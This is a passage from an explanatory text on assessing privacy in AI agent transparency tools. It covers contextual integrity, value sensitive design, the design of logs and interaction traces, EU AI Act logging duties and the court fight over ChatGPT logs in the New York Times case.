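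American telephone law addresses a similar problem by allowing a phone company's employees to intercept calls when necessary to provide the service, but prohibiting random monitoring except for mechanical or quality checks. Nissenbaum calls this "a brilliant compromise" because it keeps the network working without discouraging private conversation. A deployer could let staff compare requested and booked dates for a sample of appointments, and read a patient's symptoms only when they can't understand a particular fault otherwise. The flow is acceptable with those conditions and a ban on other uses, but not in the version in the table, where staff look whenever they think it would be useful.

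### Passenger records in Europe

A study of air travel shows how researchers can measure norms. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a national passenger information unit. Software checks the data against police databases and criteria for suspicious travel. A person then reviews each match, and the unit sends the police, customs or border guards those that still look serious. Passengers can't find out what the criteria are.

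*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) describes this system in the theory's terms. The passenger is the subject, the airline is the sender, the information unit is the recipient, the booking data are the information type, and the directive supplies most of the transmission principles. The paper also examines false positives, which EU law leaves largely unaddressed. Terrorists and serious criminals are so rare among passengers that even a 99.9% accurate system would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year in the EU.

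The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023 to find out how many false alarms people would accept. Half answered about air travel and half about sea travel, where some countries already want to use similar checks. Each respondent read about a screening of 200 passengers that produced a random number of false alarms, from 1 to 30, and then chose whether to prioritise identifying criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy. For someone who saw 10 false alarms, the researchers took the limit to be above 10 if the person chose security and below 10 if they chose privacy. They used a statistical model to combine these ranges into an estimate.

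The estimated limit was about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers for air travel (12.9%) and 22 for sea travel (11.1%). Women's limit was about 29% higher than men's. At the air travel limit, flights in and out of the EU would lead to roughly 140,000 manual checks a day, and the researchers doubt that the system could cope.

The exact percentages warrant caution. No respondent saw more than 30 false alarms, so an estimate of 26 is near the top of the range the survey tested and depends a good deal on the model. The scenario assumed that the human reviewer always cleared innocent people. Finns also trust their police more than people in many countries do, and respondents may have thought of false alarms as something that happens to others. Only 2.1% of the sample, or about 33 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, so the survey provides little evidence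 about the views of people who may be more likely to attract suspicion. The difference between air and sea is more reliable, because random assignment made the two groups comparable.

Wernick and colleagues used contextual integrity only to describe the system and measure expectations. They left out the evaluative steps because EU law already sets the values the system is supposed to respect. Their survey is therefore evidence about what people accept, which belongs in step five, but it doesn't establish that flagging one innocent passenger in eight is justified. A deployer could similarly survey its users about access by safety staff, varying who reads the record and when, but it would still have to evaluate the answers.

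### Unjust and purchased norms

Wernick and colleagues suggest that people accept more surveillance in air travel partly because they have grown used to it. This points to a weakness in contextual integrity. If norms follow practice, a company or government can create the norm later used to excuse its conduct. For example, if most deployers began selling booking records to insurers, people might come to expect it within ten years, and an assessor who compared a new agent with existing practice would find nothing unusual.

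Norms can also be unfair from the start. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argue that privileged people have the most say in setting norms, a criticism that Kumar and colleagues discuss. Nissenbaum starts by favouring existing norms because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, but hopes the evaluation will expose norms that merely serve the powerful.

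The evaluative steps can do that. In step seven, the assessor asks who is made worse off, and the answer would count against selling medical bookings however common it had become. Nissenbaum also insists that contexts are social domains, so a deployer can't cite its own business model as the norm. But the assessor may never reach the evaluative steps. In the glossary's version of the procedure, the analysis ends when a flow conforms to the existing norm, so any practice that follows a bad norm passes without being evaluated.

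For this reason, an assessor of a transparency tool should apply steps seven and eight even to flows that conform, at least where the recipient has power over the subject. Recording when a norm arose and who promoted it also helps. An expectation that patients and doctors have shared for generations deserves more weight than one that deployers introduced through their terms of service two years ago. This makes the procedure longer, but for the clinic it would add only two evaluations, and the one for the police would be worth doing anyway.

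### New technologies without a norm

Prégent (2025) makes a more radical criticism in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, arguing that contextual integrity can assess such technologies only after new norms have settled. Socially disruptive technologies are those that upset the norms and values of the setting they enter, as the contraceptive pill and civil aviation did.

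Nissenbaum assessed web search by comparing it with a public library, where librarians keep borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should keep queries confidential too. Prégent objects that the library's norms get their authority from having developed in libraries, so an assessor can't simply apply them to the web. An assessor who compared search with newspapers or television, which are also public sources of information, might have started from a norm of open access and found no problem. Even the library comparison offered conflicting norms, since the librarians' code required confidentiality, while the USA Patriot Act gave the government access to borrowing records after the attacks of September 2001. An assessor could therefore choose a comparison to get the result they wanted.

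Nissenbaum's later work partly addresses this. She accepts that many new flows have no reasonable precursor, and says an assessor can map the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. The assessment of the safety staff followed this approach. Telephone law suggested a workable condition, but the case for access rested on what it would do for patients, and would hold even if that law had never existed.

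Prégent replies that the evaluative steps need stable values, and that a disruptive technology changes those too. Values are also open to dispute in ordinary times, and Prégent cites the sociologist James Rule, who doubts that reasonable observers will agree on them. For instance, Nissenbaum takes the values of American health care to be relieving suffering and curing illness, but one could argue from how the system operates that it values efficiency and quick access to the market.

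How serious this is depends on the tool. A booking agent changes how patients reach a clinic, but patients still want to be treated and doctors still need to know the truth, so the purposes of health care are steady enough to support a judgement. An agent that acted as someone's doctor, friend and financial adviser at once would be much harder to evaluate, because it would be unclear which context's purposes should prevail. Prégent admits that there is no clear threshold for when a technology counts as disruptive. Someone who has to approve a tool next month can't wait for norms to settle, and by the time they did, the deployer would have had years to shape them.

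An assessor can at least test whether the verdict depends on a contested value. If efficiency ranks first in the clinic example, the secret sale to an insurer still looks bad, because patients who delay care often cost more to treat later. The verdict on safety staff depends more on the ranking. Someone who cares most about preventing errors would let them read more records than someone who cares most about confidentiality, and the procedure can't settle that difference. When a verdict changes with the ranking, the assessor should say so and set a date for review. The assessor can then use stakeholder methods to find out how the people affected would rank the values.

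### The theory in court

An approach that suits a careful assessor may work badly as a legal rule. Suppose the patient sues the deployer for selling the booking record, and the judge has to apply contextual integrity. The deployer's lawyers argue that the agent is a shopping assistant, so the relevant context is commerce, where companies routinely share customer data. They hire experts on consumer expectations and point to a privacy policy that the patient accepted. The patient has one lawyer and no experts. Because there are so many values and possible contexts to argue over, the side with more money has more ways to use it.

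The effects could also build up in the companies' favour. A deployer that loses can alter one parameter, perhaps by selling the records through a broker, and try again. If it wins, the practice can continue and people get used to it, which weakens the next patient's claim. Because each judgement concerns a particular context, a victory for patients may do little to help students or tenants.

This is a prediction about litigation, and a determined court might prove it wrong. Consent-based rules have also let companies collect a great deal of data, so contextual integrity might still be an improvement. But the evaluative steps don't answer the objection and arguably make it worse, since every value the judge has to consider is another point for the lawyers to contest.

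A better answer is to use the theory to write rules and give courts something simpler to apply. Nissenbaum notes that the five parameters let regulators adjust a rule precisely, by restricting certain recipients or changing a condition, instead of choosing between a ban and free flow. After an evaluation like the one above, a regulator could prohibit deployers from giving medical booking records to insurers unless the patient asks them to in support of a claim. A judge could enforce that rule without deciding what health care is for. The drafting would still attract lobbyists, but patients' groups could take part in it, and an individual patient would not have to win the whole argument again in court.

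### Borrowing only the name

Contextual integrity has become popular enough that people sometimes cite it for checks that have little to do with it. *CI Washing Bingo* uses Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu's term "CI washing" for uses of the framework that drop its main commitments. It lists mistakes such as leaving out parameters, treating legal compliance as proof that a norm is satisfied, and substituting users' privacy settings for shared norms.

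Software developers can easily make the mistake of checking only one parameter. Suppose the deployer installs a filter that stops medical words from leaving its logs and advertises this as contextual integrity. The filter checks only the information type. It would remove "cardiology" from the record that the patient requested for the £60 dispute, even though that flow is appropriate. It would also let the deployer sell an insurer the clinic's street address and the dates of three visits, because these contain no medical words. Checking only the recipient, or only whether the patient had consented, would lead to similar mistakes.

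Partial use of the theory can be legitimate if the user is open about it, as Wernick and colleagues were when they used it only for description. A deployer that claims fuller use should be able to produce, for each flow, all five parameters, the norm it compared them with, evidence that people hold that norm, and its reasons for accepting any departure. The assessor should send back a document that contains only a list of sensitive data types and a link to the privacy policy.

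## Finding value conflicts with value sensitive design

The deployer's safety staff were a hard case for contextual integrity because the verdict depended on whether someone cared more about preventing errors or protecting confidentiality. Value sensitive design is a way to find out what people care about and look for designs that make such trade-offs less severe. Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as what is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics.

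### Three kinds of investigation

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide value sensitive design into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects and what the values at stake mean. In an empirical one, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn how people understand those values and whether they act as they say they do. In a technical one, they study how the technology's features help or hinder a value, or they build new features. For example, a blurred video link between offices shows that a colleague is in but hides what they are doing, so it protects privacy better than a sharp picture.

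Designers repeat these investigations as the design changes. In an early project on browser cookies, researchers first defined informed consent as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used this definition to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both had become better at telling users about cookies, but they still accepted every cookie by default.

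The researchers then redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, and users could click on an entry to manage it. Their evaluations drew attention to how people who get too many requests for consent become numb to them and answer by rote. The researchers therefore added a sixth part to their definition, minimal distraction. A deployer that asked users to approve every line of an agent's log would probably have the same problem.

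### Whom the tool affects

Direct stakeholders interact with a technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. One early study concerned offices where screens showed live video of a public square. The employees watching were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the square were indirect ones. According to Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024) in *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, the employees might gain a sense of connection, while the passers-by might lose their anonymity without consenting.

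Suppose a deployer runs an agent that reads its users' messages, contacts businesses and makes bookings. It plans to keep interaction traces and to attach an identifier to the agent's requests. A first list of stakeholders might look like this:

| Group | Type | What they might gain | What they might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Direct | Evidence for a refund | Control over a record of their purchases, contacts and movements |
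| The deployer's staff | Direct | A way to find and fix faults | Time, and legal protection if the trace shows they were careless |
| Auditors | Direct | Evidence they can check for themselves | Safety from blame, if sensitive files leak while in their care |
| People named in a user's messages | Indirect | Proof that the agent misused their details | Secrecy about an illness or an address |
| Workers whose acts appear in traces | Indirect | Proof that the agent made the mistake | Freedom from having a manager time their work |
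| Victims of misuse | Indirect | A way to find whoever ran a scam | Privacy about how the scam worked on them |

Whether users are direct stakeholders depends on the design. *Methods*, a teaching text on technology policy, gives the example of a health record that doctors can read and patients can't. The patients are indirect stakeholders until the hospital gives them access. Similarly, someone who uses the agent but can't read its trace is a direct stakeholder in the agent but only an indirect one in the trace.

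The list of indirect stakeholders can get very long. Friedman and colleagues recommend listing as many groups as possible, then prioritizing people the technology affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. For example, a user might tell the agent to send flowers to a friend who is hiding from a violent former partner. The friend may never have heard of the deployer, but the deployer's trace now contains her address, so she should be near the top of the list.

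The same person can also see a tool differently depending on their position. In a study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, participants first imagined being a parent who used the app, then a parent whose child had a friend with the app. An assessor could ask users about the trace their own agent keeps, then about a trace that a friend's agent keeps of their messages. Someone who wants their own agent's trace to help them get refunds may well object to the friend's.

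### Asking people who fear being identified

People with the most to fear from a tool are unlikely to answer a survey from the company that plans to deploy it. They would also be right to worry about the research, because a spreadsheet that lists a participant as "in hiding from former husband" could be more dangerous than the trace.

Friedman and colleagues say that people with little power need ways to contribute that are as free of risk as possible. They suggest that representatives or advocates speak for people who lack the competence to take part. This also suits people for whom taking part is dangerous. For example, a women's refuge could run the sessions for an assessor and pass on only the concerns, so that neither the assessor nor the deployer learns who attended.

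Assessors can ask questions that aren't about the participants' own lives. In one project, homeless young people wrote short stories about mobile phones and safety, and the researchers learned from these what mattered to the writers. A story about an invented character can explain a danger without revealing the writer's history. The young people also marked on a map where they felt safe and unsafe. An assessor working with people in hiding should skip the mapping exercise, because a map of the places someone fears can also show where they go.

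Another technique is to vary one feature at a time, so that people can say where a design becomes unacceptable without having to explain why. Researchers studying public records asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, by city, by neighbourhood and by home address. For an agent identifier, the assessor could ask people whether it would be all right for one shop to recognise the agent on a second visit, then for two shops, then for any website for a year.

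Routine research records can identify participants despite these precautions. Such records include signed consent forms, bank transfers, calendar invitations and the network addresses that online surveys collect. Spoken consent, cash payments and paper questionnaires avoid most of them. Designers need only a general description of each concern, such as "a former partner who knows my old account could use a permanent identifier to find my new town", so the researchers can destroy their notes once they have written these descriptions.

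Sometimes the assessor needs to know how many people are in danger. Randomised response, a long-established survey technique, can estimate this without recording who they are. Each person flips a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes", and anyone who gets tails says truthfully whether being traced would put them in physical danger. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person is in danger. If 112 of 200 people say yes, about 100 of them said it because they got heads. The other 12 came from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 12% of the whole group are in danger.

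This protection makes the result much less precise. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for a direct question. Reducing it to 4.5 would take about 1,900 people. For a small survey, an anonymous direct question asked through an organisation that participants trust is usually more useful.

### Value dams and flows

After collecting people's views, designers have to choose among the options. Miller and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2007, when they designed CodeCOOP, a system for a large software company. The University of Washington's *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations* describes the method as a way to turn data on users' views and values into decisions about features.

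Employees used CodeCOOP to share code and knowledge. Both those who asked questions and those who answered them had reputations to protect, and the designers also had to consider privacy and awareness of what others were doing. The options included technical features, such as anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used a contribution, and management policies, such as whether contributors would get credit in their annual performance reviews.

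In this method, designers first remove any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose (a value dam). From the remaining options, they favour those that a good percentage find appealing (value flows). Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, report that researchers have used a threshold of about 7–10% for dams, and that the right threshold is an open question. They give no figure for flows.

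In the groupware study, the method produced features and policies that the developers judged to balance privacy, anonymity and reputation. The company deployed the system, so the method can work under commercial conditions. But the study covered only one company, so it can't show whether choosing the most popular features would have worked as well. The risks were also mostly professional, such as looking foolish in front of colleagues, and a threshold that suits those risks may not suit a risk of violence.

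A percentage threshold also means little in a small group. Among 13 people, one strong objection is 7.7%, so at a 7% threshold any participant could veto any design.

### An invented survey of 200 people

The following invented survey shows how the choice of rule can change the verdict. A deployer asks 200 people to rate four designs for an agent identifier from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The first design has no identifier. The second is a label that identifies the requester as an AI agent and names its deployer. The third is a pairwise pseudonym, which differs for each service. The fourth is a single permanent identifier visible to every service.

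| Design | Average rating | Strongly oppose (1) | Support (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 2.48 | 50 people (25%) | 40 people (20%) |
| Label naming the deployer | 3.30 | 10 people (5%) | 90 people (45%) |
| Pairwise pseudonym | 3.72 | 6 people (3%) | 130 people (65%) |
| Single permanent identifier | 4.06 | 24 people (12%) | 160 people (80%) |

If the deployer goes by the average, it will choose the permanent identifier, which most people like because shops recognise them and complaints are quick to resolve. But the 24 people who strongly oppose it are hiding from violent former partners or criminal gangs, and fear that someone could use it to find them. With a dam at 10%, the deployer would reject both the permanent identifier and having no identifier, and would choose the pairwise pseudonym, the more popular of the two remaining designs.

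The average is misleading partly because the scale stops at 1. Someone who finds the permanent identifier mildly sinister and someone who thinks it could get them killed may both give it a 1. If the 24 people in danger had been able to answer −2, the identifier's average would have fallen to 3.70, slightly below the pseudonym's.

The dam rule gives the better answer here, but partly by luck. Even with a random sample, the true share of strong opponents could be anywhere from about 8% to 17%, a range that includes the threshold. If only 8 of the 200 people had been in danger, strong opposition would have been 4% and the permanent identifier would have passed, even though each of those eight people would have faced the same risk as before.

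The rule also leaves out people's reasons for objecting. If the 24 opponents had been running scams through their agents, they would have disliked the permanent identifier just as strongly, and their objection would have been an argument in its favour. An assessor should therefore treat the threshold as a warning and look into every strong objection, including those below it. Even one person's credible account of serious danger should stop a design until somebody removes the danger.

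The deployer might offer the permanent identifier as the default and let people in danger opt out. This could help, but if 80% of customers kept the identifier, shops might treat agents without it as suspicious. Opting out would then mark the people it was supposed to protect. Making the pseudonym the default avoids this problem, because people in danger look like everyone else.

### Redesigning before trading

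The philosopher Ibo van de Poel introduced the values hierarchy, a technique that helps designers see where two values conflict. As Gammon and colleagues explain, the hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Each requirement serves a norm, and each norm serves a value.

In the identifier survey, the value of accountability might lead to the norm that buyers can get an answer about a wrong purchase. The deployer's engineers turned that norm into a requirement for one permanent identifier. Privacy might lead to the norm that nobody can follow a buyer from shop to shop, which requires identifiers that differ between shops. These requirements are incompatible, but a pseudonym plus an order number would satisfy both norms, because a buyer could complain to one shop without letting two shops match their records of that buyer.

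Sometimes the norms themselves conflict. If investigators must be able to find a scammer who has used ten shops, somebody has to be able to connect the records from all ten. A redesign can limit who connects them and when, but some of the conflict will remain.

Van de Poel has also compared ways of dealing with conflicts like this. Designers can put all the values on one scale and choose the design with the highest total, as in cost-benefit analysis, or decide directly how much of one value to give up for another. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can also reconsider what a value requires, or look for an innovation that eases the conflict.

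For transparency tools, it makes sense to look for an innovation first and then set minimums. Putting everything on one scale has the same weakness as the average rating, because enough small conveniences can outweigh a danger to a few people. A minimum such as "no shop can work out where a user has moved to" prevents this. If the minimums can't all be met together, someone has to lower one and explain why.

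The research on phones for teenagers includes two attempts to ease a conflict. Friedman and Hendry report that researchers used dams and flows to identify data that an app should not collect and data that it should share only in emergencies. Parents could then get help in a crisis without following their children every day. *Methods* describes a hypothetical service called uSafe, which would store a teenager's texts and photographs for six months and release them only under a warrant, even to the teenager. That would keep curious parents out, but it would be a poor model for a purchase record, because a buyer would need a warrant to claim a refund.

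Some of the best changes are to rules. CodeCOOP's designers worked on the software and the company's reward policy together. A deployer that keeps traces of employees' work could likewise replace their names with codes and agree with them that managers won't use the traces in appraisals. The codes alone wouldn't hide who did what in a team of three, and the agreement would be hard to trust if every manager could see the names. Using both would give employees less reason to evade the record-keeping.

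Software may also help designers spot conflicts. *HM-Req* (2026) presents a dashboard for people who write requirements for systems that monitor humans. Of 17 participants, 16 thought the dashboard was quite or extremely likely to make conflicts between stakeholders' values easier to detect. Ten would use it in the first stakeholder workshops, though two thought that was too early because requirements change quickly then. These are opinions about usefulness, and counting the real conflicts found with and without the dashboard would provide stronger evidence.

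### Whose values count, and for how much

Value sensitive design doesn't include a theory of which values matter most. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list the method's ethical underpinnings among the field's unanswered questions. Designers have tried to fill this gap with ranking procedures such as the best-worst method, in which experts pick the most and least important criteria and compare the rest with those two. According to *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026), some researchers worry that the best-worst method overlooks or misrepresents what individual users value.

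A defender can fairly reply that the method is meant to work alongside an ethical theory, and that people who disagree about ethics can still use it to find out whom a tool would hurt, provided the assessor states the ethical commitments before seeing the survey results. One might be that no amount of convenience justifies exposing someone to serious violence. Otherwise, the assessor can pick whichever principle supports the design the deployer already wanted.

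An assessor could also mistake preferences for rights. If 80% of people support a permanent identifier, we learn what they want for themselves, but they still have no right to give up someone else's safety. Friedman and colleagues warn more generally that facts about what people value don't settle what is right. The assessor should therefore remove designs that violate legal or moral rights before the survey begins. For instance, if people have a legal right to see the records about them, the questionnaire shouldn't include a design that denies them access, however many customers would accept it for a lower price.

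The hardest criticism to answer is about power, because the company that pays for the work usually decides who takes part. In the invented survey, the deployer could have recruited only its most frequent customers and found two strong opponents instead of 24. The permanent identifier would then have passed the dam rule, and the deployer could still have called the process value sensitive. Friedman and colleagues concede in their workshop report that projects have not directly addressed power, and that researchers decide which stakeholders are heard.

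The method does include some safeguards. Friedman and colleagues want designers to justify which groups they include and leave out, and to separate their own values from those the project has publicly agreed to support. The designers of one city planning simulation leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project was committed to treating all sides even-handedly, so they held regular reviews to keep their own leanings from shaping the simulation.

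A sponsor can give plausible reasons for leaving people out, so these safeguards are weak without outside help. The assessor could publish a draft stakeholder list and let refuges, unions and consumer groups add to it. Organisations that speak for people in danger should get their funding from someone other than the deployer, or at least have funding that doesn't depend on what they say. If the deployer refuses to include a group that would bear a serious risk, the assessor should withhold approval, because surveying the other groups can't make up for the missing one.

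There is also little evidence that value sensitive design leads to better technology. Friedman and colleagues say that early projects counted as successes if they showed the approach was possible, and they call for a collection of failed projects as well as successful ones. Assessors still have good reason to use the method to find value conflicts, but until researchers compare it with other design methods, assessors have less reason to trust a tool because its makers used it.

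### When stakeholders and the flow test disagree

Talking to stakeholders can reveal that the assessor's description of the information flows is incomplete. It can also reveal harms that don't come from an inappropriate flow, such as employees rushing their checks because the software times them. It also produces alternative designs, which the assessor can put through the flow test.

Sometimes stakeholders object strongly to a flow that passes the test. Customers have given shops account numbers for decades, so sending a shop an agent's permanent identifier might look normal. When people in hiding object, the assessor should ask what they expect to happen next. They might explain that shops sell purchase data to brokers, who could match the identifier across shops and reveal where someone now lives. The assessor had left out this second flow, and it may well fail the test. If the assessor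 finds no missing flow but the danger is credible, the design still needs to change.

Suppose a deployer offers users a 5% discount for permission to sell their clinic bookings to insurers, and 85% accept. The sale would still breach medical confidentiality, and most who accept are probably healthy and expect to lose nothing. Patients with heart trouble couldn't escape higher premiums by refusing, because insurers would soon learn to treat a refusal as a sign of illness. The assessor should reject the sale despite its popularity.

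If neither problem explains the disagreement, the assessor may have found a conflict that no available design removes. The assessor should then record which group each option would disadvantage and ask that group, or its advocates, to respond before anyone approves the tool.

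## Assessing logs and interaction traces

Logs and interaction traces usually contain more detail about users than watermarks or agent identifiers do, and most of that detail is in a few fields. An assessor should therefore ask the deployer for a sample entry, with invented data, for each kind of action the agent takes.

### What an entry contains

Ojewale and colleagues propose a common format for records of AI systems. They designed it mainly to trace how an organisation builds and changes a model, but it can also record single requests. The table shows the format filled in for the moment when the travel company's agent requested the wrong ticket.

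| Field | In this booking | What an investigator uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | 7f31 | To cite this entry and no other |
| Timestamp | 2 May, 09:14:07 | To put events in order |
| System | Flight-booking service | To find the component involved |
| Actor | Agent for account 20817 | To find out who acted, and for whom |
| Event type | Booking request sent | To pick out purchases from other steps |
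| Model identifier | Version 4.2 | To check whether other users of that version had the same problem |
| Dataset identifier | Training set 11 | To look for the fault in the training data |
| Deployment identifier | UK website, release 88 | To recover the settings in force |
| Details | Lisbon, 14 June, £320, non-refundable | To see exactly what the agent sent |
| Previous and current hash | Two short codes | To detect later changes |
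| Signature (optional) | The booking service's | To confirm which system wrote the entry |

Most of these fields describe the system. Information about the traveller is mainly in the actor and details fields, and the format doesn't specify what goes in the details field. One developer might record only a date and a price there, while another records the whole conversation, and both could truthfully tell an assessor that they follow the same standard.

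Organisations can extend the format with rules for a particular sector. One rule might require an approval entry before any entry that records the deployment of a new model. Another, for agents that spend money, could require an entry showing the user's authorisation before each purchase. This would supply the evidence of authority that many traces lack.

### From entries to a trace

The software links separate entries into a trace by giving every step in a task the same trace number and recording which earlier step led to it. Here is a possible trace of the Lisbon booking, showing the parts that two different investigators would use.

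| Step | Follows from | Entry | Needed for the refund | Needed to fix the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Traveller asks for "Lisbon on 14 May, Mum's operation is on the 15th" | The destination and date | The destination and date |
| 2 | 1 | Agent reads the traveller's calendar for May and June | No | Only if it took the wrong month from there |
| 3 | 2 | Agent searches for flights | No | The dates it searched |
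| 4 | 3 | Agent requests a ticket for 14 June | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | Airline confirms and charges £320 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 5 | Agent tells the traveller that the flight is booked | Yes | No |

The ombudsman deciding the refund doesn't need the calendar, because the deployer is responsible for the mistake whatever caused it. The engineer may need the calendar but not the account number. Neither needs to know about the operation, which is the most sensitive item in the trace and is there only because the traveller mentioned it.

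Chan and colleagues list an agent's internal reasoning, its criticism of its own work and its management of memory as other possible categories of log. A memory log would help if the agent had stored "prefers June" in March and acted on it in May. They also point out that investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents when one continues the other's work. This can be necessary to find a delayed fault, but it also means that a user who replaces an agent can still be linked to the old agent's records. An assessor should ask what happens to the old trace numbers when a user changes agents.

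### Checking without keeping

Real-time monitoring can stop some bad conduct without adding to these records. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages as they arrive, which it can do without storing everyone's chats. A monitor on the booking agent could compare the date the traveller asked for with the date in the purchase request and pause the purchase if they differ. The traveller would confirm or correct the date, and the deployer could then discard both dates.

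Some monitoring has to combine information about several agents. If a group of pricing agents colludes, each one's prices may look normal, so the monitor has to look for prices that move together. It can do this with a running statistic, but it needs some form of identifier to tell which agents took part.

A monitor reads every interaction even if it stores none of them, and most deployers will want to keep the cases it flags. Suppose a monitor checks 400,000 bookings for stolen cards, and 100 of them involve one. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it flags about 2,090 bookings, of which roughly 2,000 belong to honest travellers. A deployer that keeps "only suspicious activity" would therefore keep mostly innocent people's records. It should delete the record of a flagged booking soon after a person has cleared it, and let users ask for human review when a monitor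 blocks their agent, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

If a traveller complains that the monitor wrongly blocked a purchase, the deployer needs at least a record of the rule the monitor applied and the values it compared.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. An ordinary travel-booking agent fits neither category, so the logging requirement would not apply to it.

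The Act also uses "deployer" differently, to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. It calls the company that develops the system and puts it on the market the "provider". An employer that uses another company's hiring agent is a deployer under the Act, even if the other company runs the software.

Three articles set out the logging duties:

- Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system once it is in use.
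- Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, makes providers keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, gives deployers the same duty. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

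Six months is a minimum, though other law, especially data protection law, can set a different period.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed all three duties. The dates in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
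| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

These dates don't apply to every product. The Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products for which most of the Act doesn't apply directly. For other products, the European Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to say where. Under the exception for older systems, a hiring system that an employer adopts in November 2027 and never significantly changes could be permanently exempt from the logging duties.

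The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. Technical standards could fill this gap, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Here the log must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It need not contain the faces of people who did not match. That protects passers-by, but it also means an auditor can't tell from these logs how often the system missed someone it should have recognised.

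For most high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a log that serves certain purposes. A deployer therefore can't defend a broad log by saying that the Act requires it, and has to explain why each field serves one of those purposes. The Omnibus also states that EU data protection law continues to apply.

### Chat logs in the New York Times case

OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations to run its service, and has since had to preserve and disclose some of them as evidence in copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors brought related claims. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI usually removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep chats that users had already deleted, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit.

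OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although it kept what it had already set aside. The order did not affect developers whose agreements with OpenAI meant it stored none of their data. A court can override a company's promise to delete records later, but it is much harder to demand records that the company never made.

The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations, and first asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business customers. OpenAI holds tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

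OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It told the court that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the proposal. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

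The plaintiffs had a reasonable argument for seeking the other chats. Measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't, just as a regulator measuring wrong bookings needs a random sample. But the plaintiffs needed the number of those conversations more than their contents. A neutral expert could have read the sample and reported totals, although the two sides would first have had to agree on what counted as a copy.

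Letting OpenAI do the search would also have required the plaintiffs to trust it. In a request for sanctions, they have since accused the company of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Even as allegations, these claims show why a court may not accept a design that leaves all the searching to the organisation under investigation, however well it protects users.

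The demands have continued to grow. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected works (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). By early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

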